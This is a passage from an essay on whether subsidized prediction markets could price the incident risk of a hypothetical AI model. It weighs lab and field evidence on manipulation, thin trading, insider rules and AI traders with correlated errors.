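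*Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists several other experiments with a single contract that found substantial mispricing. Markets have done much better with one contract for each possible answer and clues that are certain to be true. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, the truth was one of three states. Four of the eight traders could rule out one false state, and the other four could rule out the other. The traders had also practiced in earlier rounds. When nobody had a reason to mislead, the contract with the highest price matched the truth in more than 90% of markets.

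Evidence about M is more like the clues in Deck and colleagues' markets. A safety test can miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one, and evaluators usually can't rule out every possibility but one. The 90% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a market would price M's risk.

### A trader paid to mislead

The first laboratory studies of manipulation were reassuring. As Deck and colleagues describe it, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some traders extra for a higher median price. The others knew which way these traders wanted to push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation had no effect. In a follow-up by Oprea and others, manipulators earned a bonus if outside observers guessed a particular outcome. The manipulators tried to move prices but did not make the observers less accurate.

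In both experiments the manipulators bore their own trading losses, and each would have preferred to let the others pay for the manipulation. Deck and colleagues removed these obstacles. Their manipulator acted alone, knew the true outcome and had four times as much cash as each ordinary trader, or a third of all the money in the market. The experimenters ignored the manipulator's trading losses and paid up to $12.50 a round, based only on how well the manipulator misled a group of forecasters, who watched the market and invested according to what they thought would happen.

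The correlation between average prices and correct probabilities fell to 0.02. The manipulators kept the price near the middle and did not usually push it far toward the wrong answer. Average prices were between 46 and 72 in all 20 rounds, although the correct probabilities ranged from 1.5% to 98.5%. Forecasters with no earlier experience in the experiment still followed the price.

This collapse is harder to interpret because the study had only one session under each set of conditions, so all the manipulated prices come from the same eight ordinary traders. In four of the 20 rounds no manipulator was active, though the traders didn't know this. Average prices in those rounds were still between 56 and 63, while the correct probabilities ranged from 6% to 98.5%. Perhaps suspicion alone made the traders ignore the price, or perhaps this group would have traded badly anyway.

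The manipulators mainly affected completed trades, and other traders' posted offers remained informative. An observer of an order book could therefore partly guard against manipulation by checking the offers as well as the latest price. An LMSR has no posted offers, so the sponsor would have to check who moved the price and how much each person staked.

It seems to matter whether honest traders know which way someone wants to push the price. They knew in the 2006 experiment, but not in Deck and colleagues' markets, where the manipulator pushed the price away from a truth that no other trader knew. This is another reason to make evaluators trade under their own names and declare their interests. If everyone knows that a trader's employer profits from the release of M, they can be suspicious when that trader lowers the price.

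### Managers who stop listening

Manipulation can also do harm by making the sponsor distrust an accurate price. Choo and colleagues tested this by adding four managers, who saw all the trades and then voted on a policy. Each manager gained 400 points if the group chose the policy that fitted the true state and lost 400 if it chose one that didn't. If the group kept the status quo, each manager gained 100 points whatever the true state was. In some rounds, two of the eight traders stood to gain 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

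| | Highest price matched the truth, no manipulators | Highest price matched the truth, with manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knew whether there were manipulators | 93% | 75% |
| Others knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators | 95% | 68% |

In rounds where there were no manipulators but people thought there might be, the prices were as informative as ever. The managers still gave up 37% of what they could have gained from the right policy, because they were reluctant to act on the prices.

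When manipulators were present, the managers would still have done well to always choose the policy with the highest price. At success rates of 75% and 68%, this would have earned them an average of about 200 and 145 points a round. Instead, they sometimes ignored the market and sometimes voted against it, and earned less than the 100 points they could have earned without ever looking at it. The manipulators averaged more than 600 points, compared with the 250 that Choo and colleagues estimate they would have earned by doing nothing.

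A sponsor could avoid this second-guessing by committing in advance to a release threshold, but that creates the bad incentives described in the previous section. The sponsor could instead check the market before relying on it, by including several contracts on test results that the sponsor will soon know.

The managers may not be alone in distrusting markets. Choo and colleagues cite experiments by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020), who compared markets with groups that communicated directly, when some people had a reason to mislead. The markets pooled information better, but both participants and outside observers trusted the groups more. The experiments are also a reason for caution about the iterated poll, which did well among students whose pay depended only on the group's accuracy. Healy and colleagues did not test it with someone who wanted the group to reach the wrong answer. In a poll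 of ten, a developer's employee could lower the average estimate without staking much money, whereas in a market they would at least lose money if an incident followed.

### From coin flips to safety tests

Expert evaluators might do better than these students because they would have weeks instead of minutes, much more money at stake and some experience of judging such evidence. But larger stakes could also make bluffing and manipulation more worthwhile. The laboratory studies don't show which effect would be stronger, because even Deck and colleagues' manipulators were competing for a few dollars a round.

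In other respects the students had the easier job. They usually knew how reliable their clues were, whereas nobody knows how often a particular cyberattack test misses a dangerous model. The experimenters also knew which outcome had occurred, while a developer may fail to report an incident. The clues in the coin tasks were separate draws, so two students who agreed had two pieces of evidence, but two evaluators who agree about M may have read the same test log. None of these experiments required people to pay for a test, so we can learn little from them about whether a subsidy would produce new evidence.

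Comparisons between methods are probably more useful than the size of the errors, since the students faced the same kind of task under each method. But the ranking of the methods changed when Healy and colleagues increased the number of outcomes from two to eight, and it could change again with ten experts and a rare event. A sponsor could test this fairly cheaply by dividing an older model's test logs among its own evaluators and withholding some of the results. Half the evaluators could then predict the withheld results in a market and the other half in an iterated poll, with the same total budget for each.

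## Markets in the field and what thin trading did to them

Traders in the field have other work to do, unlike students in a laboratory. Sponsors can lose interest, and sometimes nobody knows the answer. Intelligence researchers and large companies have used Hanson's market maker under these conditions for years. Their experience shows how much trading a sponsor can expect, but they published much less about accuracy.

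### Ten thousand users, 200 forecasts a day

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for two large markets that used the LMSR. One of them, DAGGRE, ran from September 2011 to May 2013 and forecast foreign events. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, by Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, reports that it had about 300 users a month and about 100 questions open at a time. The project paid users a total of $3,000 a month, or about $10 each, regardless of how well they forecast.

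Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology. It had more than 10,000 users and about 800 questions, but only about 200 forecasts a day (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015, *SciCast*). That is an average of one forecast per question every four days, and one per user every 50 days. Ten evaluators who traded as often as the average SciCast user would together make only 36 trades in 180 days. One point on the team's calibration chart came from a single forecast, when someone briefly moved a price to the top of its range and then moved it back.

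SciCast's users mostly played for points. Small cash payments for activity caused large spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. In November 2014 the team began a four-month contest for accuracy, with $2,250 in Amazon credit for each of the 15 best forecasters and $225 for each of the next 135. The prizes totaled about $64,000, or roughly $2.70 per forecast if people kept trading at the usual rate. Paying for accuracy is safer than paying for activity, because someone paid per trade can earn money without knowing anything, by moving a price by a cent and back again.

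IARPA's flyer *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* says independent testing found that SciCast beat accuracy benchmarks "by up to 40%". This is encouraging, but it is a best case, and the flyer gives no average. IARPA had scheduled the program to end in June 2015. According to Wikipedia's *SciCast*, the market had lost its main funding and suspended operations by January 2016, and the new sponsor its team expected had not appeared. SciCast had thousands of users but still depended on a sponsor to keep paying for the forecasts.

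### Play money at work

More than a hundred companies had run internal markets by 2009, according to the economist Koleman Strumpf's introduction to *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009), a journal issue with reports from several of the organizers. Henry Berg and Todd Proebsting, who ran many LMSR markets at Microsoft, describe how to set up such markets but don't report how accurate theirs were.

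They found it hard to choose b because they had to guess how many people would trade. They picked the b at which the price would reach 99% if every expected trader put all their money on the same outcome. For the example contract, which opens at 10 cents, this rule gives a b of $10,000 if there are ten evaluators with about $4,500 each. For a b of $690,000, which is enough to pay for the $50,000 test, the ten evaluators would need about $310,000 each.

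Berg and Proebsting also began raising b as more money entered a market. In a commentary on their article, Hanson warns that traders who see such a change coming can exploit it. Suppose a trader pushes the example price from 10 to 50 cents while b is $10,000, waits for the sponsor to double b, and then pushes the price back. If the true probability is 10%, the trader gains about $3,680 on average without adding any information. A sponsor should therefore raise b only without warning or after the price has been steady for some time.

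Trading at Microsoft spiked when a market opened or the organizers sent a reminder, and then declined. The organizers responded by rewarding people for visiting the site, whether or not they traded. They paid most of the prize money through a raffle in which successful traders got more tickets, because a prize for the top trader encourages risky bets, a weakness of SciCast's contest. This problem would be worse with ten evaluators, since someone in last place could win only with a risky bet, such as a large one on an incident they thought unlikely.

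Inkling, a company that sold prediction markets to other firms, had a larger sample. Its co-founder Adam Siegel reports that 65% to 75% of invited employees typically signed up. A few of them traded constantly, many made a few trades a month, and the rest stopped after one or two trades. Siegel recommends at least 15 to 20 traders for each market, but says companies often wanted to pilot with five to seven friends. By this rule of thumb, a panel of ten is too small even if everyone trades.

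Siegel's team checked more than 7,000 markets and found that final prices were close to how often the events happened, with the largest gap for prices between 40% and 50%. This shows that the prices were calibrated, but not that they were informative. If one model in ten caused an incident, a price of 10 cents for every model would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Final prices can also look accurate because the answer is almost public by the time trading stops.

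Running a market also takes staff time. Siegel estimates 8 to 12 hours a week for the first three months and 2 to 4 hours a week after that. For the 180-day contract, that is 130 to 210 hours. At $100 an hour, administration would cost the sponsor at least $13,000, about four times its maximum expected loss to traders when b is $10,000. Spreading this cost over many contracts would make sense.

Inkling's pilots failed when too few people traded, when organizers asked questions that nobody could settle, such as whether to invest in a technology, or when senior managers feared embarrassing answers. Employees, for their part, worried about revealing problems to their bosses. Siegel describes an IT manager at an energy company whose project was late and over budget. The vice-presidents in charge knew little about it because their deputies hid the problems from them. Siegel and Strumpf both want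 trading to be anonymous so that people like this manager can speak safely.

Anonymity conflicts with the earlier advice to make evaluators trade under their own names. Conflicts of interest are a problem in companies too. General Electric let employees trade on their own research proposals and gave the research budget to the proposal with the highest price. The economist Marco Ottaviani notes that employees tried very hard to push up the prices of their own ideas. An independent sponsor could require traders to disclose their names and interests to it, then show other traders only the interests. A developer running its own market would need an outsider to hold the names.

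### A push that lasted two months

In the field it's usually hard to tell whether manipulation worked, because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved this problem with a randomized experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet a play currency called mana. In each market they chose at random whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

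Manifold uses an automated market maker, but not the LMSR. It holds a pool of yes shares and no shares, and in the simplest case the price of a yes share is the fraction of the pool made up of no shares. When someone spends mana on yes shares, the market maker turns each mana into one share of each kind and adds them to the pool. It then gives the buyer enough yes shares from the pool to bring the number of yes shares multiplied by the number of no shares back to its earlier value. If the pool starts with 1,000 shares of each kind, spending about 106 mana buys 201 yes shares and moves the price from 50% to 55%. At the time, users could convert 106 mana into a $1.06 donation to charity.

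Rasooly and Rozzi's trades, which contained no information, created a gap of about 10 points between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. Other traders narrowed the gap to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, which left about 56% of the original effect. The margin of error at 60 days ran from roughly 3 to 8 points, so the effect was still clearly above zero.

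| Type of market | Effect remaining after a week | Effect remaining in the other markets |
|---|---|---|
| More trading in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 81% |
| Same question also on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 53% | 77% |
| More traders | 67% | 83% |
| More comments | 69% | 84% |
| More trading in total | 69% | 81% |

Of these differences, only the one for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't choose which markets would be busy, so something else about the busy markets may have made them recover faster. But all the differences are in the direction their theory predicts. Even the quarter of markets with the most traders, which had 56 on average, had undone only 37% of the push after a week.

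The study excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, so a panel of ten would have just met the minimum. Rasooly and Rozzi also simulated a market with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, and the price recovered only about 40% of the way, however long they waited. It recovered further when traders agreed with one another at the start, and not at all when they adopted the market price as their own belief. Evaluators who had tested M themselves would probably be less swayed by a false price than those who hadn't.

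On the example contract, a manipulator who pushed the price down from 10 to 5 cents would have to deposit $6,930 and would lose about $210 on average if the true probability was 10%. If the market recovered as slowly as the Manifold markets with fewer traders, the price would still be below 6 cents a week later. A sponsor that approves models when the price is below a set threshold could approve this one in the meantime.

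The main reason for optimism is that evaluators would earn much more for correcting a price than traders did in these experiments. In the Manifold example, moving the price from 55% back to 50% earns about 5 mana on average, worth five cents as a charitable donation, although traders also cared about their rankings. An evaluator who moved the example price from 5 cents back to 10 would expect to make about $210. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets where people could win cash, using four-point pushes that cost about $16 each, and the results over six days were broadly similar. But traders would still have earned very little by correcting those prices, so we can't infer from the experiments how fast ten well-paid specialists would react.

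Siegel's experience suggests that a sponsor should expect manipulation once a market draws public attention. Inkling ran public markets on the 2007 Chicago city council elections, and supporters of some candidates opened extra accounts to raise their candidates' prices, but only after the local press started reporting on the market. A price that decides whether a company can release a product would attract much more attention.

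### Billions of dollars, mostly on sports

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest commercial exchanges, have plenty of traders, but few bet on questions that a policymaker would ask. Dan Schwarz (2026), in the magazine *Asterisk*, reports that about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi is bet on sports, and more than 80% on Polymarket is bet on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market, took about 194,000 markets, removed the categories he thought could never be useful, and used AI tools to sort the rest. This left 6,797 potentially useful markets, of which 5,703 had settled.

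Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter markets, trading and accuracy had no statistically significant relationship. Schwarz suggests that large short-term markets may attract less informed people, or may consist of a few people betting thousands of dollars each. The 180-day contract would be in the longer group, but paying for more trades may not improve its accuracy as much as this correlation suggests, because people probably trade more on questions with plenty of public information.

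The most relevant failure is in public health. In July 2021 Kalshi began offering weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the kind of questions that advocates of prediction markets had asked for. The markets averaged about $8,000 in trading and had several big misses. A contract on whether Germany would exceed 35,000 cases in a week of December 2021 traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it paid out. Schwarz considers the trading too thin to be credible. One miss doesn't prove that, because events priced at 3% should sometimes happen and few traders could have foreseen a new variant. Schwarz also found that no hospital system or disease agency started using the prices.

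Markets on risks such as wars and bank failures attract more trading, with a median of $82,000. But Schwarz finds that they help people follow a danger already in the news, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. A sponsor of a safety market wants to learn about problems that only one or two evaluators have noticed. Public attention won't draw those evaluators to trade, so the sponsor has to give them another reason.

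Trading is still thin even though the exchanges have grown. The median useful market had $81,000 in trading around the 2024 election and has about $42,000 now, and accuracy hasn't improved since early 2025. Financial contracts are also thinly traded, even though professionals understand them well. In *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use*, Baird-Remba (2026) reports that the two exchanges have handled nearly $100 billion in total, but that trading in financial and economic contracts is patchy and individual trades move prices a lot. In another article, Baird-Remba found that Jump Trading, Susquehanna and a few other professional market makers were experimenting with the exchanges, but that most market makers stayed away because of patchy liquidity and legal concerns.

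St. Clair (2026) reports in *Big investors turn to off-exchange prediction markets* that large investors now arrange event contracts privately, in deals as large as $10 million. These deals may reflect valuable information that people who watch only the exchange price won't see directly.

### What it costs to trade with people who know

Market makers on Kalshi are firms and individuals who post offers and hope to profit when others accept them. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, used 41.6 million trades to measure how these market makers fare against better-informed traders. Trades moved prices more in "single-name" markets, which are about one company or person, than in markets on broad subjects such as inflation or share indexes. In single-name markets, a few insiders may know the answer. A contract on model M would be an extreme single-name market.

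Losses to insiders are large because each contract pays either $1 or nothing. Someone who sells an incident contract at 50 cents to a buyer who knows an incident will happen loses 50 cents. Sellers usually protect themselves with the gap between buying and selling prices, but on Kalshi this earns them only about 3 cents per contract. That covers the losses if no more than 6% of customers know the outcome. If 20% knew, the full gap would have to be about 20 cents, which would drive away many other traders.

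Market makers nevertheless earned an average of 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, more than twice the 0.82 cents they earned in broad ones. Other traders covered the losses by paying too much for "yes". They bought "yes" in about 60% of single-name trades, but only about 31% of those trades were in markets that ended in "yes". For example, members of a Miami fraternity learned from Jeff Bezos's stepson that Bezos would not attend the 2026 Super Bowl, and bet that he wouldn't. Market makers lost money to them but still made $29,274 on the contract, because many others had bet that Bezos would attend.

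A safety contract probably won't attract optimistic fans, so the sponsor has to cover the losses. When an evaluator correctly moves the example price from 10 to 30 cents, the sponsor loses an average of about 11 cents per contract sold. Private market makers would have little reason to offer the same service without the sponsor's money.

Bartlett and O'Hara describe a Kalshi market in which the informed traders were those who knew the rules better than everyone else. The market was on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers" about three minutes into the call, and the price jumped to about 90 cents. Over the next 40 minutes, traders who realized that the rules required the exact phrase drove it below 40 cents. Market makers lost $75,754 over the life of the contract. The sponsor of a safety market could lose money the same way, without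 learning anything about the model, if one evaluator read the contract closely and noticed that a likely kind of incident didn't meet the legal definition.

### Finding out why a market is thin

A subsidized market maker helps when the people with the right evidence couldn't otherwise profit from trading on it. Hanson quotes Ken Kittlitz, a software engineer at the prediction market software vendor Consensus Point, who wrote that markets with Hanson's market maker had at least ten times as many trades as those without it. This is a vendor's estimate, and more trades don't necessarily mean better prices.

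*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes a randomized comparison of order books and LMSR markets with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The LMSR markets were more accurate, especially on questions that attracted little trading. This is the strongest field evidence for using an automated market maker in a thin market. It doesn't show that a larger subsidy would have helped more, and even the thinly traded questions had far more potential traders than a market of ten evaluators would.

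In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024), Whitaker and Mazlish argue that markets need gamblers and that few gamblers care about policy questions. Some economists and entrepreneurs instead blame thin markets on gambling laws, but Whitaker and Mazlish point out that Britain allows betting on almost anything and still has few markets on science or policy. They also predicted that the industry would not grow dramatically even without legal obstacles. They were wrong about the total, since billions of dollars are now traded each month, but most of the growth has been in sports, which fits their argument. This suggests that a safety contract would remain thin on a public exchange even if it were legal and easy to trade.

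A subsidy won't make institutions use the answer either. Schwarz notes that Metaculus, where he used to work, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with minimal effect on institutions. A regulator that pays for a market to inform a decision is in a better position, because it has already chosen the question and intends to use the answer. But it could still lose enthusiasm if the results might embarrass it, as Siegel saw happen with managers who sponsored markets in companies.

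A market can also be thin because nobody who is allowed to trade knows anything useful. Strumpf gives the example of predicting the decision of a secretive government committee. If only the developer has seen how M behaves without its safeguards, and its staff can't trade, a larger subsidy will encourage outsiders to bet more on their guesses but won't give them access to the model. Whitaker and Mazlish similarly think that information in general is usually expensive to discover, and that people rarely have it already and need only an offer of payment to reveal it.

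More liquidity can make prices less accurate. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), the economist Paul Tetlock studied short-term sports and financial contracts on the TradeSports exchange. Prices in the more liquid markets were no closer to the outcomes, and were sometimes further away. One explanation he offers is that people who leave offers open underestimate how much others may know. Informed traders then have to buy up these offers before the price moves, so the price responds more slowly to news.

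TradeSports used an order book, with liquidity supplied by traders rather than a sponsor. But a large liquidity parameter b slows price changes in an LMSR market in the same way, especially when the informed evaluators have little money to stake.

Before raising b, a sponsor who sees little trading should ask the evaluators why they haven't traded. Those who are short of money need a smaller b or more capital, and those who doubt that an incident would reach an official channel need a better contract. If the evaluators lack evidence, giving them access to the model would probably help more than raising b. Raising it from $10,000 to $100,000 would increase the sponsor's worst-case loss from about $23,000 to $230,000 without giving the evaluators any new evidence to trade on.

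## Markets on AI and markets with AI traders

The big exchanges already offer contracts about AI, but mostly on which company is ahead. Schwarz, in Asterisk, counts a few dozen on Kalshi and Polymarket, with about $25 million in trading. People have traded $3.8 billion on the exchanges' contracts about wars, epidemics, bank failures and other risks. A sponsor who wants a price on model M would therefore have to pay for a new market and find traders for it, some of which could be AI systems.

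### Contracts on which lab is ahead

Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model pay according to Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Schwarz thinks a week is too short to help anyone make a decision, and notes that AI experts don't consider the votes a credible measure of ability. He can't see how the prices would help a company choose a supplier or a policymaker choose a regulation. Schwarz has a commercial interest in finding markets inadequate because he runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, but anyone can check the contract terms he criticizes.

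Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026), in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, also find Polymarket's AI questions too coarse. They want contracts on benchmark scores, and on official employment and wage figures for individual occupations up to five years ahead. Their main aim is to help students, companies and governments prepare for AI's effects on jobs. They think a good contract needs an outcome that anyone can check, a data source that will keep publishing, a quantity too large for a trader to influence, and enough public interest.

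The contract on M does poorly by these standards. Tracing an incident to M takes judgment, and the data come from one company's reports. Someone holding incident contracts could profit by provoking an incident, whereas nobody can easily shift national employment in an occupation. Only about ten people are well placed to trade. Even if labs and donors paid for everything Fradkin and colleagues ask for, a regulator would probably learn much more from the prices about jobs than about whether to release a particular model.

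### Paying people to post offers

Fradkin and colleagues want AI labs, large technology companies and donors to pay for these markets, because traders avoid thin markets, which keeps them thin. They say a sponsor could either put up money on both sides of a contract and trade with anyone, as an LMSR does, or reward other people for posting offers. Fradkin and colleagues consider the second option more natural, and Polymarket already allows it. They don't know how much money it would take and want to run experiments to find out.

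One Polymarket trader hoped to raise $55,000 to fund rewards in ten AI markets for six months, at $30 a day each. At the time, Polymarket was spending about $17,000 a day on rewards across the site, but only $5 a day on a contract about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The $30 was a guess based on experience, and the trader admitted that they would profit personally from busier markets. The trader promised more trading but left open whether prices would become more accurate.

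Rewards of $30 a day for the contract on M would cost $5,400 over 180 days. The table compares these rewards with the LMSR from the earlier sections.

| | Liquidity rewards, $30 a day | LMSR, b of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's cost if the price never moves | $5,400 | $0 |
| Average cost if evaluators correctly move the price from 10 to 30 cents | $5,400 | $1,540 |
| Most the sponsor can lose | $5,400 | $23,030 |
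| Who loses money to better-informed traders | Whoever posted the offers | The sponsor |
| What happens if nobody posts offers | No trading | Trading continues |

The last two rows matter most for a safety market. If someone earning the rewards sold incident contracts at the LMSR's prices while an evaluator correctly moved the price from 10 to 30 cents, the seller would lose $1,540 on average, or 51 days of rewards. Anyone who suspected that an evaluator had found a problem would do better to withdraw their offers, and the evaluator would then have nobody to trade with. The trader assumed in the proposal that this would rarely happen, because the chance of a distant AI milestone barely changes from hour to hour. But a single test result could triple the price of the contract on M.

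Rewards have a fixed cost, and the sponsor doesn't need to choose b. They suit a public question with many potential traders, where Fradkin and colleagues hope trading will eventually continue without a sponsor. A 180-day contract with ten potential traders probably won't reach that point.

### When the best-informed traders are insiders

Many of the people who know most about M would break rules by trading on that knowledge on a public exchange. American commodities rules generally forbid people to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that authorities accuse a Google engineer of betting on Polymarket with inside knowledge of what people were searching for. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes how the exchanges are also trying to curb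 insider trading.

Employers are adding their own restrictions. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports that an Apple filing limits betting on inside information by staff and contractors. Parisi's *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (2026) mentions allegations against employees of Google and the accounting firm KPMG, and cites experts who advise companies to write policies and train staff. Outside evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements with a developer could face similar limits.

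These rules conflict with the purpose of a safety market, because the sponsor is paying for confidential evidence. A private market would work better. The developer would give named staff and outside evaluators written permission to trade, and only they and the sponsor would see the price. If the price were public, a jump from 10 to 30 cents would reveal that someone had found a problem, and investors could react before anyone had explained it. But a developer could refuse permission to its harshest critics, so a regulator running the market should choose the traders itself.

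Giving traders their stakes would also spare employees from risking their own savings on their employer's product. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. Researchers received $25 to trade in each of five markets, and after trading closed, they kept their final balance from one market picked at random. They had to make at least three trades to collect the money. A careless bet could therefore reduce their payout, unlike in the earlier example, where the sponsor absorbed all the losses.

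The grants would have to be much larger for the contract on M. With b at $10,000, ten evaluators with $25 each could together raise the price from 10 cents to only about 12. The sponsor would have to give each evaluator $2,510, or $25,100 in total, for any one of them to be able to raise it to 30 cents. Paying out on one market in five would spread that cost over five models, but would also cut the expected reward for each trade to a fifth. Play money would be cheaper still, but an evaluator who spends $50,000 on a test can't recover that money in points.

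### More trades for a few dollars

AI systems could supply traders to an empty market at little cost. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes asking FutureSearch's system whether Americans' rate of colds would halve by 2040. The forecast cost $8, took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At that price, an AI trader could cover its research costs by moving the example price little more than a cent in the right direction. Small prizes also attract many developers. Outside developers entered 111 bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, which offered $50,000, or about $170 a question.

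AI traders are also much more active than people. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own results, and could search the web, write notes and trade. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market. The models averaged eight or nine trades a day each, while the average SciCast user made one forecast every 50 days.

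All six models lost between 16% and 31% of their accounts, about $14,400 in total. Models that did more research didn't do better. On Polymarket, where they could choose any market, their average loss over four weeks was only 1.1%, but one model never traded. Kalshi and Polymarket often rejected the models' orders because nobody would trade at their price, a problem that an automated market maker would have solved. Losing traders like these could help reward informed evaluators, but a sponsor would have more control if it raised b instead.

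Zhang and colleagues tested models current in January 2026, and newer systems seem to trade better. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest.

Contests with fixed questions measure forecasting skill more clearly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance, though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. The gap between the teams was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus uses a logarithmic scale, so on a yes-or-no contract with b at $10,000, a 0.26-point advantage would be worth about $26 and a 20-point advantage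 about $2,000. On another benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found AI systems roughly level with elite human forecasters in July 2026.

Metaculus questions cover topics such as Tesla's deliveries, for which anyone can find evidence. The results suggest that AI traders could turn public information about M into a good probability, but not that they could guess what an evaluator found in a private test.

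This creates a new way to waste the subsidy. Suppose public information justifies a price of 15 cents, but the sponsor opens the market at 10. The first AI trader to notice would make about $120 on average if b is $10,000, or about $8,400 if b is $690,000, from research that costs a few dollars. The sponsor should buy several AI forecasts beforehand to set the opening price. The subsidy would then pay mainly for evidence that the AI forecasters couldn't find.

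### Ten models or one model ten times

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose n equally good forecasters make errors that have a correlation of ρ with one another. Averaging their forecasts is then only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between errors | What 10 models are worth | What 100 models are worth |
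|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 independent forecasters | 100 independent forecasters |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding 90 more models to the first ten barely improves the combined forecast. Nobody knows the correlation for judgments about AI safety, but forecasts on other subjects suggest it can be high. Six leading models predicted every match of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. On average, they got the outcome right 64% of the time, about the same as always picking the bookmaker's favorite, which they usually did. They agreed with one another far more often than they were right, so taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy.

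Metaculus's results are harder to interpret. In spring 2026, the best bot alone scored 4.5 points below the professional team, while groups of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below it. Larger groups did worse, and in the summer, all 274 bots pooled together scored 12 points below the professionals. Metaculus attributes the decline to weaker bots joining the group, which could explain it without any shared errors. But going from the best two bots to the best ten made little difference, and it should have helped noticeably if their errors were independent. The data are too noisy to tell which explanation matters more. The developer of the best open-source bot tried to limit shared errors by including xAI's Grok, whose forecasts had a low correlation with those of the other models.

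AI traders with the same evidence could also mistake one another's trades for independent findings, like the two evaluators who used the same test logs and moved the price to 36 cents instead of 20. A third trader making the same mistake would raise it to 56 cents, which would look to the sponsor like three traders agreeing that M is dangerous. One developer can open a hundred accounts, so besides counting the traders, as the first section recommended, the sponsor needs to know which model each account uses and what evidence that model has seen.

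AI traders may also fail to correct a wrong price. *Not So Fast*, a reply to the Forecasting Research Institute by Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for some questions, and 442 of 527 scored worse than those prices. Traders anchored to the market price would leave a manipulated price uncorrected, as in Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations. A sponsor could reduce this risk by collecting each AI system's forecast before showing it the price.

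An experiment that Chakravorti and colleagues ran in 2023 shows that a busy automated market can contain very little information. They asked whether 30 published findings would replicate, and used an LMSR market with software agents much simpler than language models. Each agent represented one of 402 past replication studies and bought contracts when a new paper resembled that study. When the agents traded alone, all 30 final prices were between 61 and 76 cents, although only 17 of the findings replicated. These prices had an average Brier score of 0.249, compared with 0.250 for a constant price of 50 cents.

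When human researchers joined, the score improved only to 0.246. The agents had $500 each and the humans $25, so the humans had limited influence. The paper concludes, using a different measure of error, that these mixed markets matched or beat the agents in most fields, but with five findings per field, the differences could easily be chance. Some of the researchers never traded, even though the team gave them money for it.

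Predicting how another model will behave is closer to what a safety evaluator does. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), six language models answered 100 math and logic questions. Three other models read each question and a short description of each unnamed model, then predicted whether its answer would be right. In half the runs, they also bet an imaginary currency at even odds. Their predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be chance. Bet size was more informative, as the predictors were right on 168 of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins but on 74% of bets of 1,000 or less.

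The predictors could have done better by always betting on the four strong models and against the two weak ones, which would have been right 86% of the time. They could have worked out this rule because they saw the results after each round. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI traders can foresee particular failures, rather than just learn which models are generally good. There was also no market price, so the predictors couldn't learn from one another.

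Even copies of one model can sometimes improve a forecast. In *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), one copy stated a probability while another wrote arguments intended to shift it as far as possible. The exchange ended after ten rounds, or sooner if the last three probabilities were close together. Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points in accuracy across five sets of questions. The GPT models' average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7, and one of the larger ones got worse on four of the five sets. Gho and colleagues call this market making, but nobody staked money and the second copy was not rewarded for being right. Since both copies had the same knowledge, any gains probably came from extra reasoning.

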